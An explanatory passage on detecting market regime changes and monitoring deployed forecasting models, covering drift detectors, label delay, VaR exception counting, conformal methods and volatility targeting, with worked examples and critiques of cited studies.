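A firm that monitors 500 shares separately, with each detector averaging one false alarm every 2,500 days, will get a false alarm about every five days if the alarms are independent. To average only one every 2,500 days firm-wide, each detector needs an interval of 1.25 million days. This raises the detection delay only from about 10 days to 17, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the interval.

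If all the shares change together, it is better to combine their evidence, and some changes are visible only this way. Suppose the correlation between shares rises from 0.1 to 0.6 while each share's volatility stays the same. Detectors that monitor one share at a time will miss the change, although it more than doubles the volatility of a portfolio of 50 shares. Monitoring two shares together gives a D of about 0.17 per day and a delay of about 47 days, while monitoring all 50 together raises D to about 7.5 and shortens the delay to one or two days.

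This last result is optimistic, because it assumes normally distributed data and the same known correlation between every pair. Fifty shares have 1,225 pairs, and estimating each correlation from past data would make the detector much less reliable. *CHASM* (2026) proposes a method for detecting changes in how several series depend on each other and on their own past.

### Comparing detectors on real data

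Detection delays are comparable only between detectors with the same false-alarm rate. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) tests how close detectors come to their intended rates on data from a water-treatment system and an electric motor. With targets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations between false alarms, two of the methods, OK-CUSUM and Scan B, came within about 11% of the target in every case. A third, PL-CUSUM, raised no alarm in 400,000 observations in four of the five conditions, which implies an interval of more than 133,000, at least 60 times the target. Such excess caution usually delays detection. The results for OK-CUSUM and Scan B are encouraging, but the researchers had 2,000 calibration sequences for each task, far more than a history of market crises can provide.

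*Scale or speed?* (2026) applies the principle to volatility regimes. It compares CUSUM, a hidden Markov filter and several classifiers at limits of 0.5 to 5 false alarms per 1,000 observations. The researchers choose each detector's settings on one set of data, apply them once to another, and report the resulting false-alarm rate. The design is fair, but it counts an alarm as a success if it comes within 100 observations of the change. In the example market, only about 13% of turbulent spells last longer than 100 days, so some of these successes would come after the turbulence had ended. The delay therefore matters as much as the share of changes detected.

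Much of the other evidence comes from software engineering, where companies look for updates that slow their programs down. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026) uses 174 series in which people marked the changes, and tries as many as 750 combinations of settings for a single method. Reporting only the best combination on the same series would overstate how well a method works in use, where its settings must be chosen in advance. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026) compares detectors with human annotators, but nearly all the detectors are offline methods that use the complete series. Their scores therefore benefit from hindsight, as smoothed probabilities do, and give little indication of how quickly a detector would respond in operation.

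### Can regime changes be forecast?

Detection starts after the change, so a reliable forecast of the change would be far more valuable. Such a forecast is impossible in the example market because a switch is equally likely on every calm day. Forecasting a switch would require a signal that moves before volatility does.

*Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books* (2026) looks for early signs of stress in order books, the lists of offers to buy and sell on an exchange. It assumes that a build-up phase comes between stable trading and stress, and tests a detector on data simulated that way. In an average run of 3,000 time steps, the detector raised 8.3 alarms. Of these, 4.5 came before stress began, and the rest were false alarms that a further filter removed. The average phase lengths imply about 37 periods of stress per run, so the detector gave early warning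 of roughly one in eight. This is a modest result for a simulation that always includes a build-up phase, which real markets may lack before many crises.

The evidence from real markets is even weaker. Poudel tried to predict errors from training data, using only the chance of switching estimated from each eight-year window, and failed. The result shows that past switches alone are a poor guide to the next one, but it doesn't rule out forecasts based on other information, such as credit conditions or option prices.

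Forecasting how long a regime will last is much easier once it has begun. If the example market is turbulent today, it has about an 82% chance of being turbulent ten days from now, compared with 9% on an average day. An alarm that comes ten days late can still be useful, because most turbulent spells that last long enough to trigger it continue for weeks more.

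## Detecting that the model has stopped working

A model's owner has to monitor the model as well as the market, because a volatility alarm doesn't show whether the model still works. Suppose a program ranks 100 shares, and a fund buys the top ten and bets against the bottom ten. If volatility doubles, the ranking may be as good as before, although the fund's positions may now be too large. The ranking can also become useless while volatility is normal, for example because investors have begun to favour a different kind of company.

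### Four things to monitor

An owner can monitor the model's inputs, outputs, uncertainty estimates, or realized errors (the differences between its forecasts and what happened).

| What to monitor | When a problem can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Immediately | A change in the relation between inputs and outcome |
| Outputs | Immediately | Errors that leave the overall mix of outputs unchanged |
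| Stated uncertainty | Immediately | Failures in which the model stays confident |
| Realized errors | When the outcome is known | Recent failures, and small ones hidden by noise |

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of medical systems, gives typical rules for detecting a problem with and without outcome data. If outcomes are available, the hospital raises an alarm when accuracy falls more than a set amount below its validation level. If they aren't, it compares the model's recent outputs or confidence with those from an earlier period. One such output is the share of patients with a sepsis alert. That share rose in 2020, which showed that something had changed but not whether the alerts were wrong.

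A model's stated confidence is a useful warning only if it falls as the model gets worse, and many models become more confident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) instead monitor how much predictive models disagree with each other, although this can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. They tested the method on hospital data and standard benchmarks, and report few false alarms when a change did no harm.

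### Label delay

Realized errors are the most direct evidence, but they arrive late. Label delay is the time between a forecast and the outcome needed to score it. A forecast for the next 20 trading days can't be scored for about four weeks. A lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults.

Averaging adds to the delay. Suppose the owner tracks an average of past scores in which each score loses half its weight every 30 days. If conditions change today, the score for today's forecast arrives on day 20, and scores from the new conditions make up half the average only around day 50, which is how long the average turbulent spell lasts in the example market. Forecasts made shortly before the change give some earlier warning, because part of the 20 days they cover falls after it.

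A year of 250 daily scores of 20-day forecasts also contains only about as much information as 12 or 13 independent scores, because forecasts made on consecutive days share 19 of their 20 days.

### Alarms about harmless changes

Because of this delay, many companies monitor the model's inputs. A typical monitor compares each day's inputs with a reference sample and raises an alarm if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Even if nothing changes, 30 independent daily tests have a 79% chance of producing at least one alarm.

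*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring periods. The population stability index, a common measure of how far a distribution has moved, gave frequent false alarms when each batch had fewer than about 200 observations. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive to real changes. Too many alarms are dangerous because engineers start to ignore them or turn the monitor off.

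A real change in the inputs may do no harm, so better statistics can't solve the whole problem. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests monitors for pretrained models that make predictions from tables of data. The best monitor, CALD, raised no alarm for most harmless changes but did for some, including changes in bank and diabetes data. The paper also proves that no monitor of this type, which works without data on outcomes, can raise alarms only for harmful changes and catch all of them. If two hospitals receive identical new patients but a cough still predicts influenza at only one of them, a monitor that uses only the symptoms must give the same result at both.

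Tests that monitor only a model's inputs can also miss a real failure. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually weakened the link between one input and the outcome without changing the distribution of the inputs. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell substantially. Tests of all 22 inputs gave no reliable alarm, and the few alerts were unrelated to the size of the change. The simulation guaranteed this result by keeping the input distribution fixed, so it shows that such failures can happen but doesn't show that they are common.

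Monitoring errors avoids many harmless alarms, but the cause of an alarm can still be unclear. In *What Changed?* (2026), detectors that monitor errors raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, even after the researchers had set them to give no false alarms on stable data. The usual response is to retrain, which the paper counts as a mistake because the relation between inputs and outcome had not changed. The alarm may still be useful, because a model's average error can rise when difficult cases become more common, as in the earlier example of a changing mix of regimes. The owner needs to know this even if retraining won't help.

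*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the model's average loss has risen too far above its original level, and ignores changes that don't raise it. This matches alarms to harm more closely than flagging every change would, but the owner has to decide how much extra loss is acceptable.

### A stock ranker in 2024

*When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) compares a monitor of market conditions with a monitor of a model's own results. The model ranked up to 100 US shares linked to artificial intelligence by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. The average rank correlation between its rankings and the returns that followed fell from 0.072 in 2016–2023 to 0.010 in the 14 months from January 2024. Sanderink attributes the fall to a shift in which AI-related shares investors favoured.

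The fall may partly be chance. Fourteen months contain only about 14 separate 20-day periods. Given how much the daily correlations vary, the difference is less than one and a half standard errors.

Sanderink then tested ways to predict whether the model would have a good day, meaning a positive rank correlation. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen good day higher than a randomly chosen bad one, and guessing gives 0.5. Treating a high VIX as a sign of trouble scored 0.449, worse than guessing. A measure based mainly on the ranker's own recent results scored 0.721. This measure also used changes in the inputs and disagreement with another model, but without those two signals it still scored 0.715.

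A gate based on this measure kept the fund out of the market on 47% of days. Of the days it allowed trading, 80% were good, compared with 66% of all days. About half of the days it skipped were also good.

The comparison has two possible flaws. The paper seems to score each day using the latest result then available, which belongs to a forecast made 20 days earlier. If so, the gate's average already included the result it was supposed to predict, and 0.721 is too high. The VIX figures also look wrong, because they put the index, on average, at the 97th percentile of its previous year during the first half of 2023, when it fell from about 22 to below 14. If the percentiles are reversed, the correct AUROC is 0.551, which is still weak.

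Label delay was costly in 2024. The rank correlation was already −0.112 in March, but the gate did not close until April. By May the fund was fully out of the market. Between March and July, the largest fall in the value of an equally weighted portfolio was 7.4%, both with and without the gate.

The paper's main results table reports these Sharpe ratios:

| Policy | Whole period | 2024 onward |
|---|---|---|
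| No gate | 2.730 | 1.650 |
| Gate, smaller positions in volatile shares | 1.886 | 0.375 |
| The same, with a cap on the most uncertain positions | 1.877 | 0.925 |

Sanderink recommends the policy in the last row, but the strategy without a gate did better in both columns. Sanderink says the gated and ungated results aren't directly comparable, because a gated fund earns nothing on the days it sits out. But an owner deciding whether to install the gate has to make that comparison. The abstract reports the same ratios for the recommended policy as the table, while the introduction reports 0.884 and 0.316.

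This evidence comes from one single-author preprint on about 100 shares from one part of the market. It supports the idea that the VIX is a poor guide to whether a particular model works, but it doesn't show that a gate based on recent results makes money.

#### Why sizing by uncertainty backfired

The system also estimated how uncertain each share's rank was. In a ranking, putting less money into uncertain positions, which is a natural use of this estimate, reduces the strongest positions.

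Sanderink measured error as the distance between a share's predicted and actual rank. A share ranked at the 95th percentile can be wrong by up to 95 points, while one in the middle can be wrong by at most 50. Even if the ranking were useless and every actual rank equally likely, the average error would be about 45 points for the first share and 25 for the second. If the fund sized positions in inverse proportion to expected error, it would put little more than half as much money into the first share as into the second, even though it makes its profit from the top and bottom of the ranking. On a typical day, the correlation between a share's uncertainty and the strength of its signal was 0.616.

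The alternative was to cut only the most uncertain 15% of positions, by 30% each. The paper's evidence on which method earns more is contradictory. Over the whole period, a version of inverse sizing that first removes the link with signal strength does slightly worse than sizing by volatility in the text, but slightly better in the results table. The argument about ranks doesn't depend on these figures.

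The uncertainty estimates would also have been useless as an alarm. They averaged 0.259 during the 2024 failure and 0.271 at other times.

### Counting VaR exceptions

Banks have used a simple monitor of realized errors since the 1990s. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out how supervisors should compare a bank's daily results with its VaR. Under the current version, *Internal models approach*, a bank counts the exceptions to its 1% VaR over the past 250 trading days. Up to four put it in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The multiplier that helps set the bank's capital requirement is 1.5 in the green zone, rises to 1.7 at the fifth exception and reaches 2 at the tenth. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank from using the model.

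The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the thresholds. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions in 250 days, so five are weak evidence of a fault. A model with three times as many exceptions as intended still has a 12.8% chance of staying in the green zone. The amber zone exists because no single threshold would rarely flag accurate models and also rarely pass faulty ones. Ten exceptions are much stronger evidence of a fault, because an accurate model has only about a 0.03% chance of producing ten or more.

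Counting exceptions is a slow way to detect the failure. If a bank in the example market keeps the VaR it set in calm conditions, exceptions occur on about 12.2% of turbulent days, so the fifth comes after about 41 turbulent days on average. More than half of turbulent spells are over by then. If the bank already had two or three exceptions from the previous calm year, as is usual with an accurate model, the wait is roughly half as long. In March 2020, volatility rose much further than in this example, and exceptions came faster.

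Much of the delay comes from recording only whether the loss exceeded the VaR. When volatility doubles, this yes-or-no record provides a quarter as much evidence per day as the return. Even a CUSUM test applied to the exceptions would take about 39 days to detect the change, if it were set to average one false alarm every 2,500 days. Counting exceptions also treats a loss just above the VaR the same as one five times as large. But it tests the bank's own claim, so a harmless change in the market doesn't trigger an alarm.

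### Adaptive conformal inference

A system can also use its errors to correct its stated uncertainty. Conformal prediction finds the size that, say, 90% of past forecast errors did not exceed, and puts an interval around each new forecast that extends that far on either side. These intervals contain about 90% of new outcomes if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, but a regime change breaks this condition.

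Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate and αₜ is the rate used to set today's interval, which covers a share 1 − αₜ of past errors. The term errₜ is 1 if today's outcome falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast αₜ adjusts.

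With a target miss rate of 10% and a step of 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. Starting from 0.10, eleven misses in a row bring it down to 0.001, where the interval is about as wide as the largest past errors. The twelfth makes it negative, and the interval becomes infinitely wide. It then always contains the outcome but gives no information, so an infinite interval is a good signal to stop the system.

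In real data, some outcomes between misses still fall inside the interval, so adjustment takes longer. In the example market, a 90% interval set in calm misses 41% of outcomes in turbulence. αₜ would have to fall to 0.001 to restore 90% coverage using only past errors from calm. With a step of 0.01, αₜ takes roughly 35 turbulent days to reach 0.02, and the interval still misses about a quarter of outcomes then. A step of 0.05 is faster, but three misses in a row would make the interval infinite, and three in a row can happen even when the model works.

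Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any data, the miss rate over T days differs from the target by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT), where α₁ is the starting rate. In the example this is 0.91/(0.01 × T). Over 2,500 days, the miss rate is within 3.6 percentage points of 10%. Over 50 days the formula gives 182 points, which is too wide to exclude any miss rate. The proof also implies a tighter limit of 11 misses above the target of 5 in the first 50 days, but this still allows 16 misses, a rate of 32%.

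The guarantee covers only the long-run average miss rate, so the intervals can still be inaccurate during the change. It also doesn't limit the size of the misses or require the intervals to be useful. For example, a method that gave an infinite interval on nine days out of every ten and an empty one on the tenth would have a miss rate of exactly 10%.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on forecasts of share-price volatility, with a step size of 0.005. It performed well for all 12 shares, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae through the 2008 crisis, where fixed intervals failed. However, they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, which could hide several bad weeks at the start of a crisis. Volatility is also known within a day, whereas with 20-day forecasts every adjustment would come 20 days late.

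### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale uses the same kind of errors to raise an alarm. For each new forecast, the test calculates the share of reference errors at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, this share, called p, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the errors have grown. For example, the bet could multiply the gambler's money by 1.5 − p each day. A large error with a p of 0.05 would then turn $1 into $1.45, and a small one with a p of 0.9 would turn it into $0.60.

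The bet is fair because the multiplier averages exactly 1 when nothing has changed. A theorem by Jean Ville shows that the chance of the money reaching $100 is then at most 1%, however long the test runs. This guarantee is stronger than CUSUM's false-alarm interval, because CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm.

The stronger guarantee makes detection slower. In the example market, the error is the size of each day's move and the reference is calm data. If the gambler starts with $1 on the day of the change, the money grows by about 16% on a typical turbulent day and reaches $100 after about 32 days. If the same bet runs through 500 calm days first, the money shrinks by about 4% on each calm day and then takes about 155 turbulent days to get back to $1.

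Standard martingales also add each new error to the reference data, so large errors soon look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses a fixed reference set, as an earlier 2026 method did, and divides the starting money among many gamblers who begin on different days. Those who haven't started lose nothing while conditions are normal. In the paper's experiments, when changes came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, this method detected them two to five times faster than earlier martingales did.

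Some slowdown is provably unavoidable. If a test must maintain a lasting limit on false alarms, its detection delay must grow at least logarithmically with the length of the calm period. A system owner who can accept an occasional false alarm may therefore prefer a test that controls the interval between false alarms.

A fixed reference set may be unrepresentative by chance, and every later comparison then shares the same error. Liu and colleagues compensate by applying a small penalty to each of the gamblers' bets. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates the exact distribution of each new error's rank, given the earlier ranks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) does not correct for the shared error and describes its false-alarm limit as only nominal, although it measured few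 false alarms.

Martingales can also raise alarms about harmless changes. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) changed the mix of people in a medical-spending dataset without making the model's 90% intervals any less reliable. A standard martingale still raised an alarm, but their method did not, because it gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. It raises an alarm if the relation between inputs and outcome changes, or if the inputs move too far for reweighting to work.

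On three datasets with harmful changes, Prinster and colleagues' method needed an average of 116 to 190 observations to detect the change, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks the rate of misses directly. Standard martingales were about as fast, so the benefit of reweighting is fewer alarms about harmless changes rather than faster detection. In use, label delay would add to these figures.

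Volatility clustering can cause false alarms in these tests too, because it breaks exchangeability even in normal times. To reduce false alarms, the owner can divide each forecast error by the volatility the model predicted for that day. If the model predicts volatility well, little clustering remains, and an alarm is better evidence that the model has stopped working.

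## Cutting exposure when volatility rises

When volatility jumps, the owner of a trading system usually can't tell yet whether the model still works. Holding smaller positions in the meantime reduces the loss if the model has stopped working. Four rules for cutting positions are common, and many funds combine them.

| Rule | Exposure | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | Never above a set multiple of capital | None about current conditions |
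| Volatility targeting | Target volatility divided by estimated volatility | Recent returns |
| Loss limit | Full until losses reach a set amount, then zero | The fund's own running result |
| Staged cuts | One of a few set levels, depending on an alarm | A detector and a description of normal conditions |

### Volatility targeting and its lag

A fund with a target of 1% a day puts all its capital into the example market when it estimates volatility at 1%, and half when it estimates 2%. Most funds give recent days more weight in the estimate. A common method updates the variance, the square of volatility, after each day's return:

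new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (today's return)²

The number 0.94 is called the decay. With this decay, the weight on any one day's return halves about every 11 days.

Suppose the volatility estimate is 1% when turbulence begins and volatility doubles to 2%. After n turbulent days, the variance estimate averages 4 − 3 × 0.94ⁿ, and the figures in the table come from its square root.

| Turbulent days so far | Estimated volatility | Exposure | Fund's actual daily volatility |
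|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 100% | 2.00% |
| 5 | 1.34% | 75% | 1.49% |
| 10 | 1.54% | 65% | 1.30% |
| 20 | 1.77% | 57% | 1.13% |
| 50 | 1.97% | 51% | 1.02% |

Exposure should be 50% from the first day. If the turbulence lasts, the slow cut still achieves most of the risk reduction of an instant one. Over 50 turbulent days, the standard deviation of the fund's result is about 14% with no cut, 7% with an instant cut and roughly 9% with the slow cut.

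The rule cannot reduce a loss on the first day of a turbulent spell, because the fund set that day's position the evening before. If the market falls 5% that day, the fund loses 5%. The same is true of every rule that cuts exposure only after evidence of turbulence appears. In *The Impact of Volatility Targeting*, Harvey, Hoyle and colleagues (2018) leave a full extra day between the last return they use and the trade, so their version would start to cut only on the third day.

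The lag is longer when volatility falls. Once volatility is back at 1%, the fund takes about 22 days to raise its exposure from 50% to 75%, compared with five days to cut it from 100% to 75%. Large returns from the volatile period stay in the average for weeks and outweigh the small new ones.

Some funds divide by the variance instead of the volatility. This matches the leverage formula, in which the best leverage falls to a quarter when volatility doubles. With the same estimate, exposure falls to 56% of its original level five days after volatility doubles and to 32% after 20 days. This version also requires more trading than dividing by volatility.

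A fund with many holdings should estimate the volatility of the whole portfolio, because scaling each holding separately does not account for a rise in correlation between holdings. Harvey and colleagues found that, in a portfolio of shares and bonds from 1988 to 2017, scaling each asset improved the results, and scaling the whole portfolio as well improved them further.

### Loss limits

A loss limit, or stop-loss, requires no estimate of volatility. The fund sells when its losses reach a set amount. If the fund's average return is zero, the chance that it will be down by L at some point within a year is approximately

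chance = 2 × Φ(−L/σ)

where σ is its annual volatility and Φ(x) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with a standard deviation of 1 falls below x. The factor of 2 arises because, once a fund with no expected return has touched the limit, it is equally likely to end the year above or below it. This also means that half of the funds that sell at the limit would have finished the year with a smaller loss had they held on.

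With a 5% limit, the chance is 32% when annual volatility is 5% and 62% when it is 10%. The table also includes a sound strategy that returns 5% a year on average.

| Annual volatility | Chance of hitting the limit, useless strategy | Chance of hitting the limit, sound strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 9% |
| 10% | 62% | 46% |

In calm conditions, a useless strategy is about 3.5 times as likely to hit the limit as a sound one, so hitting it is some evidence of a fault. When volatility doubles, the ratio drops to 1.3. The limit is then far more likely to close the fund, but hitting it is much weaker evidence of a fault. Even if the sound strategy's average return doubled along with its volatility, its chance of hitting the limit would rise to 32%, the same as the useless strategy's in calm conditions.

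Many firms measure the loss from the fund's highest value so far instead of its starting value, which makes a 5% limit much easier to hit. With no expected return, the chance of hitting it within a year is 63% at a volatility of 5% and 99% at 10%. Widening the limit in proportion to volatility removes the extra false alarms, but if volatility doubles, the fund can lose twice as much before anyone acts. That defeats the purpose if the owner can't afford the larger loss. A limit also doesn't guarantee the sale price. If the market opens 8% lower, a fund with a 5% limit sells at an 8% loss.

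Whether a stop-loss helps depends on what prices do after a fall. The economists Kathryn Kaminski and Andrew Lo show in a 2007 draft that a simple stop-loss always lowers a strategy's expected return if prices follow a random walk (abstract reproduced in Humbert X., *Stop-loss orders*, 2024). Past losses in a random walk don't help predict future returns, so a fund that sells just gives up the average return while it is out of the market. If that average is 0.04% a day, the fund gives up 0.8% over 20 days. If falls tend to continue, a pattern traders call momentum, the fund may avoid losses larger than the return it gives up.

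In *When do stop-loss rules stop losses?*, Kaminski and Lo (2014) tested stop-loss rules on share-index futures. When they sampled prices at longer intervals, certain rules raised the expected return and substantially reduced volatility. Dai (2021) found that stop-losses on US shares reduced risk, especially in falling markets, but earned lower average returns than an optimised benchmark portfolio. Research Affiliates, an asset manager that uses stop-losses on single positions and on whole strategies, concedes in an article for Advisor Perspectives (2025) that a fund may sell just before the rebound and lock in its maximum loss.

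### Fixed caps and staged cuts

A fixed cap is the only one of the four rules designed to limit the loss on the first day. It matters more for a fund that also targets volatility, because targeting raises exposure in quiet markets and, without a cap, can make the first day of a crisis worse. Suppose daily volatility has been 0.5% for months and the target is 1%, so the fund's leverage is 2. If volatility then jumps to 2%, the standard deviation of the fund's return on the first day is 4%, twice that of a fund that kept its leverage at 1.

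This strategy can require high leverage. Moreira and Muir (2017), in *Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, scaled a holding of the US share market each month by the inverse of the previous month's variance. The strategy needed leverage above 2.6 in one month in ten and above 6.4 in one month in a hundred. When they capped exposure at 1, the return per unit of risk hardly changed. The capped portfolio took less risk on average and so earned less, but the cap seems to have little downside for an owner who mainly wants protection.

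A staged rule moves exposure between a few set levels. For example, a fund might cut exposure to 75% when the estimated probability of turbulence passes 25%, and to 50% when it passes 50%. The table applies this rule to the earlier Hamilton filter example, in which the market falls 3% and then moves by 2% a day. Each exposure applies to the following day.

| Day | Probability of turbulence | Staged exposure | Exposure under volatility targeting |
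|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 100% | 82% |
| 2 | 41% | 75% | 78% |
| 3 | 61% | 50% | 75% |
| 6 | 93% | 50% | 68% |

The staged rule starts cutting exposure later than volatility targeting and finishes sooner. The comparison unfairly favors the staged rule, because its filter is given the volatility of both states and the chances of switching, while volatility targeting requires no assumptions about regimes. If the next crisis has a volatility of 4%, volatility targeting will keep cutting, but the staged rule will stop at 50% unless someone has added another stage. Setting a lower threshold for raising exposure than for cutting it helps keep the fund from trading back and forth when the probability hovers near a boundary.

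A false alarm costs little if the owner responds by cutting only part of the fund's exposure. In a market with an average return of 0.04% a day, halving exposure for 25 days reduces the expected return by about 0.5% of the fund's value. An owner who plans only to trim exposure can therefore use a more sensitive detector than one who plans to close the fund.

### Does targeting make risk steadier?

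Supporters of volatility targeting claim that it controls risk, limits extreme losses, and raises the return per unit of risk. These are separate claims, but evidence for one is often cited as if it supported the others.

The evidence that volatility targeting controls risk is strong. Harvey and colleagues, most of whom worked for the fund manager Man Group, tested it on more than 60 assets, with US share data going back to 1926. They scaled every series to the same volatility over the full period, so any benefit had to come from steadier risk. They calculated volatility over each rolling year. For US shares, the standard deviation of these yearly figures was 4.6 percentage points without targeting and 1.8 with it. Targeting also made volatility steadier in almost all the other assets.

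Recent tests also found that adjusting exposure can control volatility. *Single-Asset Adaptive Leveraged Volatility Control* (2026) simulated managing a US share fund to a target volatility of 15% a year from June 2000 to December 2024. The fund had a volatility of 19.1%, and the managed versions had 14.9%. A version with feedback, which also corrects for the gap between its own recent volatility and the target, missed the target by 0.4 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for a version without feedback. Part of this improvement comes from the way the paper measures the miss, which uses each method's own running estimate of volatility. *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026) also reports much more consistent volatility from year to year in portfolios of shares, bonds and gold between 2006 and 2026.

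This result is unsurprising because volatility persists and the rule responds to it. The rule does not require a forecast of direction or an assumption that the model works.

### Does it limit extreme losses?

Volatility targeting usually reduces extreme losses, though less reliably. Harvey and colleagues found that it reduced the average loss in the worst months for almost all assets. It also reduced the average gain in the best months, because some of the largest monthly gains come in turbulent markets.

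*Memory, Roughness, and Information Persistence in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper on volatility forecasting, reports the results of scaling holdings of 115 shares each week by the inverse of their forecast variance. The table compares the unmanaged portfolio with two managed ones that use different forecasts.

| Portfolio | Return per year | Volatility | Worst fall from a peak | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
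| Unmanaged | 10.9% | 14.9% | 28.5% | 0.73 |
| Managed, forecast A | 9.1% | 12.9% | 19.9% | 0.71 |
| Managed, forecast C | 9.3% | 12.7% | 17.9% | 0.73 |

An investor could also have reduced volatility to 12.7% by holding about 15% less throughout, which would have cut the worst fall to roughly 24%. The managed portfolio's worst fall was smaller than that, so the timing of its cuts helped as well as their average size. However, the Sharpe ratio did not rise.

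The same check gives the opposite result in a test on cryptocurrencies. In *Stablecoins as Dry Powder* (2026), simple volatility targeting at 20% a year reduced the worst fall from 33.0% to 18.6%, but it also reduced the annual return from 89.0% to 16.6%. Someone who had kept 38% of their money in the unmanaged portfolio would have had about the same volatility, a return of roughly 34% and a worst fall of about 13%. The test covers one mostly rising period, so it is weak evidence about crises. Targeting based on the paper's more elaborate forecasts did considerably better. In the best case at the same target, the annual return was 46.6% and the worst fall was 12.9%.

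How long a crisis lasts may explain much of the difference between good and bad results. In a 2017 study of 90 years of US share prices, summarised in Macrosynergy's *The point of volatility targeting*, Anna Dreyer and Stefan Hubrich found that large cumulative losses mostly occur when volatility stays high for a long time, which gives a slow rule time to work. In autumn 2008, for example, Moreira and Muir's strategy sold almost everything and bought back only as volatility fell. A crash that reverses within days is much harder for such a rule to handle.

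#### August 2024 and April 2025

Two recent crashes reversed quickly. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 6.1% in the first three trading days of August 2024 and had recovered by 15 August. In April 2025 it fell 12.1% in four trading days after the United States announced new tariffs. It rose 9.5% on 9 April, when the government suspended most of them, and was back at its earlier level on 2 May.

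The daily closing prices allow a rough test of volatility targeting. Suppose a fund holds the index, starts each episode fully invested with a volatility estimate of 1%, and resets its exposure every evening using the 0.94 decay. The changes below are measured from the last close before each fall and ignore dividends, interest and trading costs.

| | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Index at its low | −6.1% | −12.1% |
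| Managed fund on the same day | −5.8% | −9.4% |
| Index once it had recovered | +0.4% | +0.3% |
| Managed fund on the same day | −0.7% | −3.2% |

In August 2024 the rule gave almost no protection, because the fund's average exposure during the fall was still above 95%. In April 2025 the rule avoided more than a fifth of the fall. But by 9 April the fund had cut its exposure to half, so it received only half of that day's rebound. The fund then cut its exposure to a third, because volatility targeting responds to large moves in either direction and the rebound had raised its volatility estimate further.

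This is the cost of selling low and buying back high, which a two-day example also shows. If the market falls 5% and regains its old level the next day, an investor who does nothing breaks even. The managed fund cuts its exposure to 64% after the fall and ends 1.8% down.

A slower rule can instead cut exposure too late. A fund that reset its exposure monthly, as Moreira and Muir do, would have made no cut during April 2025, then cut by about four-fifths for May, when the index rose 6%.

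An owner may still think the rule is worth its cost. On 8 April nobody knew that the tariffs would be suspended the next day, and if the fall had continued, the managed fund would have lost about half as much as the index from then on. The two episodes were also chosen because they reversed quickly, so they show the rule's cost in short crises, which is bound to be higher than its average cost.

### Does it raise the return per unit of risk?

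The claim that targeting improves the Sharpe ratio is the most disputed of the three. Whether it holds depends on how the average return changes when volatility rises. An investor who cuts exposure loses little if average returns are no higher in turbulent markets than in calm ones, but gives up the best returns if they are much higher.

Suppose again that the example market's average return is 0.04% a day in calm, and that the fund always knows the true state. If the average return is also 0.04% in turbulence, volatility targeting raises the annual Sharpe ratio from 0.56 to 0.61. The gain is small because only an eleventh of days are turbulent. If the turbulent return is 0.16%, targeting lowers the ratio from 0.72 to 0.69. Targeting breaks even when the turbulent return is about 0.12%, three times the calm return. Hoyle and Shephard (2018), in *Volatility scaling's impact on the Sharpe ratio*,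 derive general conditions under which scaling improves the ratio.

#### The case for

Moreira and Muir found that, in US shares from 1926 to 2015, high volatility in one month predicted high volatility in the next but had little relation to the next month's average return. Their managed portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, compared with 0.42 for holding the market. They also report an alpha (the part of the managed portfolio's return that its co-movement with the unmanaged market doesn't explain) of 4.86% a year, with a standard error of 1.56 points.

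The alpha was still 3.63% after trading costs of 0.14% of the amount traded, a level meant to represent a very volatile market. The alpha was lowest between 1956 and 1985, at 2.06% with a standard error of 2.82 percentage points, because volatility varied less and the strategy had less to respond to.

#### The case against

*On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios* (Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2020) applied the same rule to 103 stock-trading strategies. Managing volatility raised the Sharpe ratio in 53 and lowered it in 50. Only eight of the increases and four of the decreases were statistically significant. For the market as a whole, the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.42 to 0.51, as Moreira and Muir had found, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

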